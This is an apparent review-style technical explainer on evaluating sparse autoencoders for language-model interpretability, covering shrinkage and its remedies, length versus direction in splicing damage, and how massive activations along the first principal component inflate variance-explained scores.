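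On a one-layer language model, gated SAEs had a γ of about 1, while standard SAEs had values below 1 that fell further as λ rose. In many places in larger models, gated SAEs also needed half as many active features for the same loss recovered. To test whether this was simply because they had solved shrinkage, the researchers froze a standard SAE's directions and learned only a new scale and offset for each feature. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the gain. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from better encoder and decoder directions, which correcting the length does not change.

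TopK autoencoders avoid the bias more simply, since they have no penalty. Gao and colleagues checked this with a test in three steps:

1. Let the encoder choose the active features for each activation.
2. Freeze that choice and the decoder.
3. Find the non-negative strengths that give the smallest squared error.

If the encoder had been underestimating the strengths, they should rise in the last step. On average, they rose in SAEs with an L1 penalty but not in TopK SAEs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated the test on a toy network with known features, using about four active features per activation. The strengths rose by 22.5% on average in the L1 SAE and changed by −0.05% in the TopK SAE. But the new strengths removed 65% of the TopK SAE's squared error, compared with 91% of the L1 SAE's. Some of the TopK SAE's original strengths had been too high and others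 too low, so the errors cancelled in the average. An SAE can therefore have inaccurate strengths even when it has no shrinkage.

An encoder can also underestimate a feature's strength because its bias has been lowered to prevent false positives. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy model. Suppose a feature's encoder output is 3 when the feature is present and 0.5 when it is absent, because other features overlap with it. A ReLU would return 3 and 0.5, so the feature would seem weakly active even when absent. Lowering the bias by 0.5 removes the false positive but also reduces the 3 to 2.5. A JumpReLU instead sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With a threshold of 1, it returns 3 and 0.

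JumpReLU SAEs also replace the L1 penalty with a penalty on the number of active features. This count has no useful gradient, so training uses an artificial one for values close to the threshold. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, these SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as gated and TopK SAEs with the same L0. *Jumping Ahead* presents them as a mild improvement.

By 2026, shrinkage and its remedies were standard background. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that shrinkage distorts the reconstruction and can lower loss recovered, and lists gated encoders, thresholds and fixed numbers of active features among the remedies. None of these makes an imperfect reconstruction full length, because training still uses squared error.

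### Normalising the activations

Since the penalty subtracts a fixed amount, the fraction a feature loses depends on the scale of the activations. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 loses 20%, but if every activation were ten times longer, the same feature would lose only 2%. The same λ can therefore cause severe shrinkage in one layer and hardly any in another.

One way to make layers comparable is to divide all activations by a single constant, chosen so that their mean squared length is one. O'Neill and colleagues do this before training and then adjust the SAE's weights so that it works on the original scale. The constant is the same for every token, so it gives the SAE no information about any particular activation.

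Gao and colleagues subtract from each activation the mean of its entries, then scale the result to length one. The SAE never receives the original length, so its features can't encode it. Splicing the reconstruction into a network requires restoring the mean and length, which are normally taken from the original activation. The scores for GPT-4 presumably benefit from this information, which the SAE didn't supply.

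A third approach, the normalised SAE, squashes each feature strength into the range from 0 to 1, adds noise during training so that active features end up close to 1, and lets the decoder directions have any length. The penalty then acts almost like a count of active features, and shortening the reconstruction no longer lowers it. In experiments on GPT-2, the ratio of lengths came very close to one, but the reconstruction error was slightly higher than for standard SAEs and loss recovered was about the same. The geometric argument may explain part of the higher error, because when a reconstruction has the wrong direction, its error is smallest at less than the full length. If a strength is nearly always 0 or 1, the SAE also needs several features to represent one direction at several strengths, and the trained dictionaries did contain features with almost identical directions.

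### Rescaling each reconstruction to the original length

The most direct remedy needs no training. It multiplies each reconstruction by the ratio of the two lengths:

x̂_rescaled = (‖x‖ ÷ ‖x̂‖) × x̂

This makes the replacement norm-preserving, but it doesn't always reduce the squared error. For a reconstruction that is too short, rescaling reduces the error only if its length, as a fraction of the original, is below 2 × cosine − 1. At a cosine of 0.9, the threshold is 80%. A reconstruction with 87% of the original length, typical of Wright and Sharkey's SAEs before fine-tuning, would need a cosine above 0.935 to benefit. (Whether rescaling improves the network's predictions is a separate question, which only splicing can answer.)

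Rescaling also makes the SAE look more informative than it is, because it uses ‖x‖, which has to be computed from the original activation that the SAE was supposed to replace. Suppose two activations are (2, 0) and (10, 0), and a poor SAE returns (1, 0) for both. The features describe the two activations identically, and the squared errors are 1 and 81. After rescaling, both reconstructions are perfect. The spliced run will then work even if the network uses the difference between 2 and 10, although nobody could learn of that difference from the features.

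The length is only one number per token, next to perhaps 50 feature strengths, but it is exact and no feature explains what it means. It would be fairer to count it as an extra component of the code, with a label that someone has to find and test. Alternatively, one can multiply every reconstruction by the same factor, 1/γ, measured on separate texts. This corrects the average shrinkage without passing on any information about individual tokens. In the example of the two activations, it would leave both reconstructions identical, as they should be.

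The effect of rescaling also depends on where one measures length from. Every reconstruction includes the decoder bias b_dec, which can be large if all activations share a common offset. Let b_dec be (10, 0), the activation (10, 1) and the reconstruction (10, 0.8). The features have lost 20% of their strength, but the reconstruction's length from the origin is 99.8% of the original. Rescaling from the origin therefore changes almost nothing and gives about (10.02, 0.80). Rescaling from the bias uses a different formula:

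x̂_rescaled = b_dec + (‖x − b_dec‖ ÷ ‖x̂ − b_dec‖) × (x̂ − b_dec)

This multiplies the feature part by 1.25 and returns (10, 1), an exact copy. It still needs one number per token from the original, and it generally doesn't preserve the length of the whole vector when the features point in the wrong direction. It also fails if no feature is active, because there is nothing to stretch.

A large bias also makes shrinkage hard to detect with γ. In this example γ is 0.998 measured from the origin but 0.8 measured from the bias. A shared offset might also explain why the last layer of Pythia-70m seemed to have no shrinkage, though Wright and Sharkey's measurements aren't enough to tell. Length from the bias is more informative for diagnosing shrinkage, but norm preservation depends on length from the origin, because the later layers receive the whole vector.

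A fair report of a rescaled SAE should therefore give the splicing score with and without rescaling, and state which point the length was measured from. If the spliced loss is 3.2 without rescaling and 3.1 with it, the SAE's own score is 3.2, and the improvement of 0.1 depends on the original lengths as well as the SAE. Also reporting the score with the constant factor 1/γ would show how much of that improvement can be achieved by correcting for average shrinkage, without using the original lengths.

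## Does the damage come from the wrong length or the wrong direction?

When researchers splice an SAE into the residual stream, nearly all the damage seems to come from errors in the reconstruction's direction rather than its length. This is because a transformer rescales the stream before each layer uses it. But it adds the output of each attention or MLP layer to the stream without rescaling it, so length matters more when an SAE reconstructs one of those outputs.

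### How normalisation removes length

In most current transformers, each attention or MLP layer works on a rescaled copy of the residual stream. GPT-2 makes this copy by layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which has three steps:

1. Subtract the average of the vector's entries from every entry.
2. Divide the result by its standard deviation.
3. Multiply each entry by a learned gain and add a learned offset.

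Many newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, use a simpler operation called RMSNorm, which leaves out the subtraction. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, write it as

RMSNorm(x) = √d × (x ÷ ‖x‖) × g

Here d is the number of entries and g contains one gain per entry. Doubling x also doubles ‖x‖, so the result stays the same. With gains of one, the activation from the worked example, (2, 3, 6), becomes (0.49, 0.74, 1.48), and so does (4, 6, 12). The reconstruction (0, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1.04, 1.39). Stretching it to the original length gives (0, 4.2, 5.6), which also becomes (0, 1.04, 1.39). The next layer therefore receives the same wrong input with or without the length correction.

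The cancellation is not quite exact, because both operations include a small constant, ε, to prevent division by zero. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026), which examines normalisation inside attention layers, shows that the remaining dependence on length falls rapidly as the vector gets longer.

LayerNorm also removes one kind of error that changes the direction. If a reconstruction adds 1 to every entry of (2, 3, 6) and returns (3, 4, 7), subtracting the mean removes the shift, and the next layer receives the same input as it would from the original. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that RMSNorm does not remove this shift.

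### What a wrong length still changes

Normalisation acts only on the copy of the stream that a layer receives. The layer adds its output to the original stream, which keeps its length. Suppose the stream carries a vector of length 10 and a later layer adds an update of length 2, which is 20% as long as the vector. If an SAE has shrunk the vector to length 9, the layer still receives the same input and produces the same update, which is now about 22% as long as the vector.

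If the update is perpendicular to the vector, it turns the stream by 11.3° in the first case and 12.5° in the second, so later layers receive a slightly different direction. This 1.2° difference is small compared with the directional errors that SAEs make. A reconstruction that has a cosine of 0.9 with the original vector is off by 26°.

More severe shrinkage has a larger effect. If the vector had shrunk to 5, the same update would turn it by 21.8°. The position of the splice also matters, because more updates follow an early one. No updates follow the last layer, and GPT-2 normalises the stream again before computing the output probabilities, so a pure length error there has practically no effect.

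*Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* reports a related test on models with RMSNorm. Halving or doubling the weights in all layers had only a small effect, because normalisation cancelled most of the change. The paper attributes the remaining effect to the additions to the residual stream. Scaling weights differs from shrinking one activation, but normalisation limits the damage in both cases.

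### Why the output of a single layer lacks this protection

Suppose the stream is (10, 0) and an MLP layer outputs (0, 2). An SAE reconstructs that output as (0, 1.6), which has the right direction but is 20% too short. The stream then becomes (10, 1.6) instead of (10, 2), so it turns by 9.1° instead of 11.3°. The next normalisation cannot undo this, because it rescales the whole sum and leaves the MLP's share too small. Restoring the output's length before the addition would repair the error completely. The same holds for an attention layer's output.

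Length therefore accounts for a larger share of the damage at these sites, but the total damage is often smaller because one layer usually contributes only a small part of the stream.

Shrinkage can also change the direction of the residual stream vector itself if the SAE has a large decoder bias, because the features shrink while the bias stays the same. In the earlier example with a bias of (10, 0), the activation is 5.7° from the bias, but the reconstruction is only 4.6° from it. Rescaling the reconstruction from the origin cannot correct this difference.

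### Gurnee's experiment

Gurnee tested length and direction separately in 2024. He used GPT-2 small and a set of residual-stream SAEs with 32 times as many features as the stream has dimensions. He ran 2 million tokens through the network, in 16,000 sequences of 128, and replaced the activations of all tokens at one layer at a time. He then measured the KL divergence between the normal and the altered predictions. These were his substitutes:

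| Substitute | Direction | Length | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE reconstruction | the SAE's | the SAE's | high |
| Random error of equal size | original plus a random error as long as the SAE's | follows from the error | much lower, but not trivial |
| Random direction with equal cosine | random, at the SAE's angle to the original | the original's or the SAE's | about the same as for the random error |
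| Original with SAE length | the original's | the SAE's | almost zero |
| Rescaled reconstruction | the SAE's | the original's | slightly higher than for the plain reconstruction |

The two substitutes that swap lengths separate the causes most clearly. Rescaling the original activation to the length of the SAE's reconstruction had almost no effect, so the shorter length alone does not explain the damage. Rescaling the reconstruction to the original length made the damage slightly worse.

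Gurnee attributes the slight worsening to the rescaled reconstruction's larger squared error. This fits the geometric argument about wrong directions. Normalisation removes the extra length from the next layer's input, but the residual stream still carries the longer wrong vector forward. Later updates are then smaller relative to that vector and correct less of it. Gurnee did not test this mechanism.

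Depending on the layer, the reconstruction caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as a random error of equal size, and it increased the loss about two to four times as much. The whole distribution of KL values shifted upwards, so the difference did not come from a few extreme tokens.

The gap might also have come from errors accumulating across tokens, because an SAE can make similar mistakes on neighbouring tokens while random errors are independent. Gurnee therefore replaced the activation at only the 32nd token in each of 16,000 sequences and measured the predictions from there on. The total damage fell, but accumulation does not explain the gap, because the reconstruction still caused more than twice the KL divergence of the random error at that token and, except in one layer, at the next.

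The gap also varied from token to token. For single tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random errors of the same size. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random error, and many others did far more. Tokens with a large gap at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers. The gap was no larger for rare tokens than for common ones.

He repeated the basic comparison with SAEs trained on attention outputs. There the reconstruction caused 0.9 to 1.7 times the KL divergence of the random error. The change in length accounted for a larger part of the difference, though how much larger depended on the layer. One would expect this where no normalisation comes between the reconstruction and the residual stream.

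Gurnee concluded that shrinkage does not cause the gap, but his controls support only the narrower claim that short length does not cause it. The proposer of the fine-tuning remedy for shrinkage noted in a comment on the post that correcting a vector's length is not quite the same as correcting its features. Shrinkage also tilts the vector towards its stronger features, and rescaling the vector does not remove that tilt. Gurnee replied that the benefits of fine-tuning probably came from scaling different features by different factors. His experiment does not show how much of the damage such a correction would remove.

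### Are random errors a fair comparison?

A random error spreads over all dimensions of the stream, including any that the network ignores. Gurnee raised this objection with a hypothetical space of 1,000 dimensions in which most activations occupy only 500. About half of a random error's squared length would fall in the unused dimensions. The SAE's error would stay almost entirely in the used ones, because both the activation and its reconstruction lie there. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a very small error, so the SAE's error would do about twice as much damage as a random one of equal length, even if nothing about it were unusual. For this effect alone to produce a ratio of 4.5, the network would have to use only about 22% of the dimensions.

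Another commenter offered an explanation more favorable to SAEs, that their errors could do more damage than random ones because the SAEs have found directions the network uses. If later layers respond to particular directions and ignore small changes along them, a random error does little harm because it is nearly perpendicular to each one. In a 768-dimensional stream, a random error of length 10 typically changes the component along any given direction by about 0.36, while an error of the same length in the strength of a single feature changes the component along that feature's direction by 10. Gurnee thought the argument made sense but was too simple, because reconstructions would then consistently do more damage than random errors, and many did not.

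To test the idea that networks suppress small disturbances, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, changed activations early in GPT-2 small and observed how the output responded. In one version they turned each vector without changing its length, so only the direction could matter. When they turned real activations towards random ones, the KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. Artificial starting points drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau. A reconstruction with a cosine of 0.9 is 26° away from the original activation. A turn of that size might thus do little harm in a random direction but much more in another.

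Normalisation does not seem to create these plateaus. *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge* (2025) found almost identical plateaus in a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm. They disappeared when the outputs of the MLP layers were held fixed, but largely remained when the attention outputs were. Tolerance of small changes in direction and insensitivity to length are therefore separate protections.

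Heimersheim and Mendel also found that moving an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving it towards a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Moving it in a completely random direction, as in Gurnee's baseline, had much less effect than either. They concluded that completely random directions make a poor baseline.

But their own comparison had a flaw. To move a fraction α of the way from an activation x towards a target t, one computes

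x + α(t − x) = (1 − α)x + αt

With α = 0.1, this adds a tenth of the target and also removes a tenth of the original activation. An SAE's error need not remove part of the original activation, so the two perturbations are hard to compare. Heimersheim later wrote in a note added to the post that he was less confident in its results about sensitive directions.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) kept the activation under test out of the perturbation direction by using the difference between two other activations, which they scaled to the size of the SAE's error and added to the original. They tried this with pairs of real activations and with pairs of covariance-matched random vectors. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two real ones is also made of features.

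They then reran Gurnee's test on 2 million tokens, with SAEs of several sparsity levels. They confirmed that reconstructions do much more damage than completely random errors of the same size, but the gap was generally much smaller against the new baselines. At layer 6, the reconstructions caused nearly the same KL divergence as the covariance-matched errors across the L0 values tested. Results at other layers varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) summarise the follow-up work as showing that the effect "disappears", which is a stronger claim than the layer-by-layer results support.

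*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that reconstructions affect the network in a similar way to real activations. When activations were moved step by step towards a target, the output changed fastest at about step 41 if the target was a real activation or its reconstruction, and at about step 52 if the target was random. A reconstruction can therefore look like a plausible activation and still be the wrong one for its token.

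The new baselines weaken the claim that SAE errors are pathological, but the damage from splicing is still just as large. At layer 6, an SAE error does about as much harm as an equally large random change built to resemble differences between real activations. Matching a random change is a low bar for a method that should preserve what the network represents. The baselines also don't affect Gurnee's findings about length, which came from comparing each activation with a scaled copy of itself and used no random direction.

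### Do newer models behave in the same way?

No one appears to have published a rerun of Gurnee's full set of substitutions on a newer model, but several experiments from 2026 compare length with direction. Naihin and Stambler exchanged either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens in a model with RMSNorm. Exchanging directions caused 219 times as much KL divergence as exchanging lengths. This ratio overstates the difference for SAEs, because exchanging directions replaces nearly everything the vector represents, while an SAE reconstruction's direction is usually close to the original.

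In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Sai Teja (2026) moved activations by the same distance either along their own direction, which changes only the length, or around a circle, which changes only the direction. They did this for all tokens in eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, a model with LayerNorm whose activations in those layers typically have lengths of 15 to 25.

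| Distance moved | Rise in loss, length changed | Rise in loss, direction changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 |

At a distance of 1, changing the direction did about 40 times as much damage as changing the length. The gap may be wider for errors like an SAE's, because the turns were in random directions, which the network partly ignores. The ratio was also high in a larger Pythia model and in OPT-1.3B, another model with LayerNorm.

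Vardhan and Sai Teja also tested whether Pythia preferred the verb form that agreed with its subject, and here changing the length did more damage. At a distance of 5, it reduced accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while changing the direction reduced it only to 87.9%. It is odd that a model whose loss has almost doubled still chooses the right verb nearly as often as before, so the result needs replication. Even so, it shows why a small rise in average loss cannot establish that length is irrelevant to every task.

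The other exception is TinyLlama-1.1B, where small changes in length raised the loss about five times as much as changes in direction did. Vardhan and Sai Teja suggest that this may be because the model uses RMSNorm. But RMSNorm removes length at least as directly as LayerNorm does, and Naihin and Stambler's swaps gave the opposite result on another model with RMSNorm, so the type of normalisation can't be the whole explanation. Vardhan and Sai Teja's interventions also differ from splicing in an SAE, which typically shortens vectors at one layer. They lengthened some vectors and shortened others, at eight layers in one run.

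*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compared the effects of rotating and weakening only part of the residual stream. Rotation disrupted the predictions far more, both in a single pass and when the model continued a text. Weakening one part of a vector also changes the direction of the whole, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. On balance, the newer evidence supports Gurnee's finding for average prediction in the residual stream, though TinyLlama is an unexplained exception.

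Naihin and Stambler also trained an SAE that restores length. Its encoder receives only the activation's direction, measured from the decoder bias, and its decoder rescales the sum of the features to the original length. On Qwen3-8B, it explained 76.7% of the variance, against 77.0% for a standard SAE, and its best single features classified labelled texts with 78.3% accuracy, against 66.7%. The higher accuracy can't be attributed to restoring length alone, because another of their designs, which reduces the influence of length on the encoder but doesn't restore it afterwards, reached about 81%. Restoring length can thus help an SAE train without improving the splice.

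### Where restoring the length can help

The table summarises the effect of rescaling a reconstruction from the origin, which makes the splice norm-preserving.

| Site of the SAE | Next operation | Harm from wrong length alone | What rescaling can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, with layers still to come | normalisation of a copy | usually small, through the relative size of later updates | very little, and it may add damage |
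| Residual stream, after the last layer | final normalisation | practically none | practically nothing |
| Attention or MLP output | addition to the stream | the layer's share of the stream is wrong | that share, if the direction is nearly right |

Stretching a vector that points in the wrong direction can increase its error, so full length is not always best, even at an attention or MLP output.

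Researchers can check whether length matters at a particular site by repeating Gurnee's control, in which the original activation keeps its direction but is given the length of the SAE reconstruction. If this causes almost no KL divergence, rescaling the reconstruction would repair little. If the divergence is substantial, they can splice in the rescaled reconstruction and see how much of the damage disappears. Multiplying the whole reconstruction by one factor cannot correct the remaining damage, which comes from feature strengths in the wrong proportion, features that should have been active but were not, or parts of the activation for which the dictionary has no feature.

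## Can a few very large activations inflate the score?

An SAE can explain more than 99.9% of the variance while missing a third of the variation in every direction but one. This happens in models where a few tokens have much larger activations than the rest. Squared error gives those tokens most of the weight, and the SAE can reconstruct most of each one's activation by matching its size along that one direction.

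### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes single entries of the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than a typical entry. It calls each one a massive activation, where "activation" means one number rather than a whole vector. Its rough definition is a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. A short sentence gave about 40,000 entries at one layer, and at most four of them were massive. These were always in the same two dimensions, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2, massive activations occur only at the first token.

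The values of these very large activations hardly depend on the text. When Sun and colleagues replaced them with their averages, LLaMA2-7B's perplexity stayed at 5.47, but setting them to zero made the perplexity too large to compute. The network therefore depends on these activations, but they act much like constants.

One use of massive activations seems to be in attention. The attention weights that a token gives to itself and earlier tokens must add up to one, so an attention head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token has useful information. In many models, most of that weight goes to the first token, whatever it is, and researchers call this token an attention sink. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, describe this as a way for the head to do almost nothing, because the sink token passes on a vector close to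 zero. When they removed the MLP output that creates the massive activations in LLaMA3 8B, the attention sinks disappeared too.

Massive activations occur mostly in middle layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them to one or two early attention or MLP layers that add huge values to the residual stream. These values persist until one or a few late layers add values of similar size and opposite sign. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) lists Phi-2 and OPT among the models where the build-up takes many layers. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the build-up is triggered when a single entry in the input to the responsible MLP layer passes a threshold.

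### How one direction comes to dominate

The first principal component, or PC1, is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most around its mean. If we could describe each activation by only one number, its position along PC1 would give the smallest squared error.

A single extreme token can determine the first principal component (PC1). Suppose one of 100 tokens has a value of 100 in some direction and zero in all others. The other 99 tokens have zero in that direction and a squared length of 1 in the remaining directions, where they average out to zero. The mean along the extreme token's direction is 1, so the squared deviations there add up to 99² + 99 × 1² = 9,900, compared with 99 in all other directions combined. That direction is therefore PC1 and holds 99% of the variance, although it only separates one token from the rest.

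Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved a general version for vectors whose mean has not been subtracted. If one token's squared length is c times the sum of all the other tokens' squared lengths, a single direction must account for at least c/(c + 1) of the total squared length.

### Splitting the FVU

The reconstruction error has a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared error, and the variance splits in the same way. Let w be the share of the variance along PC1. Dividing each part of the error by the variance in the same directions gives

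FVU = w × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w) × FVU_rest

Suppose w is 0.99 and the SAE reconstructs PC1 perfectly but misses 30% of everything else. The FVU is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003, so the SAE explains 99.7% of the variance. An SAE that reconstructed PC1 perfectly and missed everything else would still explain 99%. These two SAEs and a perfect one differ in quality, but their scores all lie between 99% and 100%.

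When the error along PC1 is negligible, FVU_rest is 1/(1 − w) times the reported FVU. That factor is 100 in this example and 1,000 if w is 0.999.

An SAE should get credit for reconstructing PC1, because the network depends on it, but that credit is little evidence of how well the SAE represents the text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced each token's value along PC1 with the average value. The loss of Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 2.58 to 8.44, and that of GPT-2 from 3.93 to 4.73. When they instead used the average for the same position in the text, GPT-2's loss was again 3.93, so its PC1 contains almost no information beyond position. Qwen's loss was still 4.44. They also trained classifiers on the activations for four tasks, such as recognising the topic of a news story. The average accuracy was 86.2% with Qwen's full activations, 86.3% without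 PC1, and 38.7% with PC1 alone.

Massive activations can also inflate scores based on the network's loss. Ablating the whole residual stream removes these activations along with everything else, and removing them alone is catastrophic for the network's performance. Some of the "loss recovered" may therefore come from restoring one nearly constant component.

### What the split reveals in real models

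Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features per token on the middle layers of ten language models, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each SAE had four times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. The table gives their results on separate test text for six of the models.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Variance explained, as usually reported | Variance missed outside PC1 |
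|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 22.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% |

The Qwen SAE has the best reported score but the worst reconstruction outside PC1, where its error is about 890 times the reported FVU. The Gemma-2-9B SAE has the worst reported score of the six, but it misses a smaller share of the variance outside PC1 than three of the others. Ranking SAEs from different models by variance explained can therefore reverse their order by reconstruction quality outside PC1. Within one model, if PC1 is reconstructed equally well, the reported score still falls as the error outside PC1 grows, but only by tiny amounts.

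### Why the most important features were the least reproducible

PC1 also affects which features look important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the spliced network's loss rose when they set each one to zero. They then retrained SAEs from different random starting points and checked whether each feature reappeared, counting a match if the cosine between two feature directions was at least 0.7. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random, though one would expect the important features to be the most stable. The top 50 were less reproducible than the whole dictionary in seven of the ten models.

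An SAE can build PC1 in many ways. Suppose PC1 is (1, 0, 0) and the SAE must reconstruct (10, 0, 0). One feature pointing along PC1 can do this with a strength of 10. Two features with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) can also do it with a strength of 8.33 each, because their second entries cancel. Another training run might learn a different pair, (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). Training a TopK SAE doesn't favor any of these solutions as long as they stay within the limit on active features.

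Such features also seem far more important than they are. If we remove the first feature of the pair, the reconstruction becomes (5, −6.67, 0). The second feature is no longer cancelled, so it adds a large error in a direction where the activation was zero. In GPT-2, Qwen and two Pythia models, Delisle and Tan reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage by removing only the part of each top feature that lay outside PC1. A researcher who used the ranking to find the features a network relies on would mostly find artefacts of one training run.

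The L1 penalty discourages this, although it also causes shrinkage. In the example, the pair has a total strength of 16.7, so it incurs a larger penalty than the single feature. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, 95 to 100% of the top 50 features recurred in each of the eight models tested. Adding a small penalty to TopK training on GPT-2 raised the share that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost the same L0 and reconstruction error. But recurrence doesn't show that a feature is meaningful, and 73% of those top features still pointed partly along PC1.

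The top-ranked features also depend on the ranking method. Delisle and Tan ranked the features of each model's SAE both by setting a feature's strength to zero and by replacing it with another of that feature's non-zero strengths. In GPT-2, 83% of the top 50 features were the same under both methods, but in Pythia-1.4B only 27.5% were.

### Taking PC1 out of the SAE's task

The correction that Delisle and Tan propose, which they call bypass, works as follows:

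1. Calculate the mean and PC1 from the training activations.
2. Subtract the mean from each activation and record its value along PC1.
3. Remove that component and train the SAE to reconstruct the remainder.
4. When splicing, add the recorded component and the mean back to the SAE's output.

If an activation is (50, 3, 4) after subtracting the mean, and PC1 is the first axis, the SAE receives (0, 3, 4). If it returns (0, 3, 3), the network receives (50, 3, 3) plus the mean.

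| Model | Variance missed outside PC1 | Top 50 features that recur | Increase in loss from splicing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.0% → 21.8% | 6.0% → 99.5% | 0.115 → 0.065 |
| GPT-2 | 14.1% → 13.7% | 5.5% → 73.0% | 0.081 → 0.074 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5% → 24.3% | 39.5% → 94.5% | 0.089 → 0.086 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.7% → 22.3% | 6.0% → 92.0% | 0.108 → 0.097 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.8% → 20.6% | 87.0% → 93.5% | 0.089 → 0.084 |
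| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% → 21.5% | 92.0% → 94.5% | 0.080 → 0.078 |

The bypass greatly improves reproducibility in the affected models, but it improves reconstruction by much only in Qwen. On Qwen's largest activations, about 63 of the standard SAE's 64 active features were partly aligned with PC1, and on ordinary tokens 27 were. In GPT-2's SAE, only 3 were on ordinary tokens, so the bypass had less capacity to free.

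Like rescaling to the original norm, bypass sends a number from the original activation around the sparse code. The two methods may even send nearly the same number, since in Pythia-1.4B the value along PC1 has a correlation above 0.999 with the activation's length. The corrected SAE thus uses 65 numbers per token, while the standard one uses 64. To match the standard count, Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs with 63 features per token plus the PC1 value. These kept 99.4% of the improvement outside PC1 in Qwen and 68 to 80% in three other models. In GPT-2, their spliced loss was no better than the standard SAE's (4.116 against 4.114). The evidence that bypass reduces damage to the network therefore comes mainly from Qwen.

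The bypass also doesn't explain PC1, so someone still has to find out what the extra number does. More than a fifth of Qwen's remaining variance is still missing from the reconstruction. In automated tests after the correction, written descriptions predicted the activity of top features better in the strongly affected models, but worse in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Across the whole dictionary, only 44 to 68% of features recurred after the correction, about as many as before.

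A researcher can instead keep the existing SAE, without retraining it, and exclude features partly aligned with PC1 from the importance ranking. This excluded 0.7 to 3.9% of active features, and 77.5 to 96% of the new top 50 features recurred. However, the reconstruction and its inflated score stay the same.

### When variance explained rises and predictions get worse

Delisle and Tan also tried whitening, which rescales the principal components before training so that their variances are more similar, then reverses the rescaling afterwards. On Qwen, the standard SAE explained slightly more of the variance than the whitened one (99.96% compared with 99.90%). But it missed more of the variance outside PC1 (32.3% compared with 19.6%) and had a higher spliced loss (2.505 compared with 2.465), so choosing by variance explained would have selected the SAE with the higher loss.

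Measuring only the variance outside PC1 would have led to the right choice here, but it can't reliably replace splicing. On GPT-2, the whitened SAE explained slightly more of the variance outside PC1 but still had the higher spliced loss, 4.136 against 4.114.

The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* reports a similar conflict when comparing models of different sizes. With 8 active features per token, variance explained in the middle layer was 81% for Pythia-70M and 96% for Pythia-410M. The larger model's activations had about 18 times as much variance per token, while the squared error was less than four times as large. But the average error as a share of each activation vector's length grew from 51% to 58%. These figures are consistent with each other, and they show that a large variance can raise an SAE's score even when its relative error grows.

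The post's other claim, that splicing harms the larger model more, has weaker support. The spliced loss was 1.77 times the normal loss in the larger model and 1.66 times in the smaller one, but the confidence intervals overlap and each SAE was trained only once. With 32 active features and ten times as much training data, the order reversed, with ratios of 1.08 in the larger model and 1.10 in the smaller one.

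### Where the problem is weak, and what excluding the first token fixes

In the two Gemma 2 models, PC1 holds less of the variance and the top features mostly recur without correction, but the reported FVU still understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of 3 to 5. The effect can vanish at the end of a network, possibly because late layers have cancelled the massive activations. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 features recur. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, however, PC1 still holds 64% of the variance.

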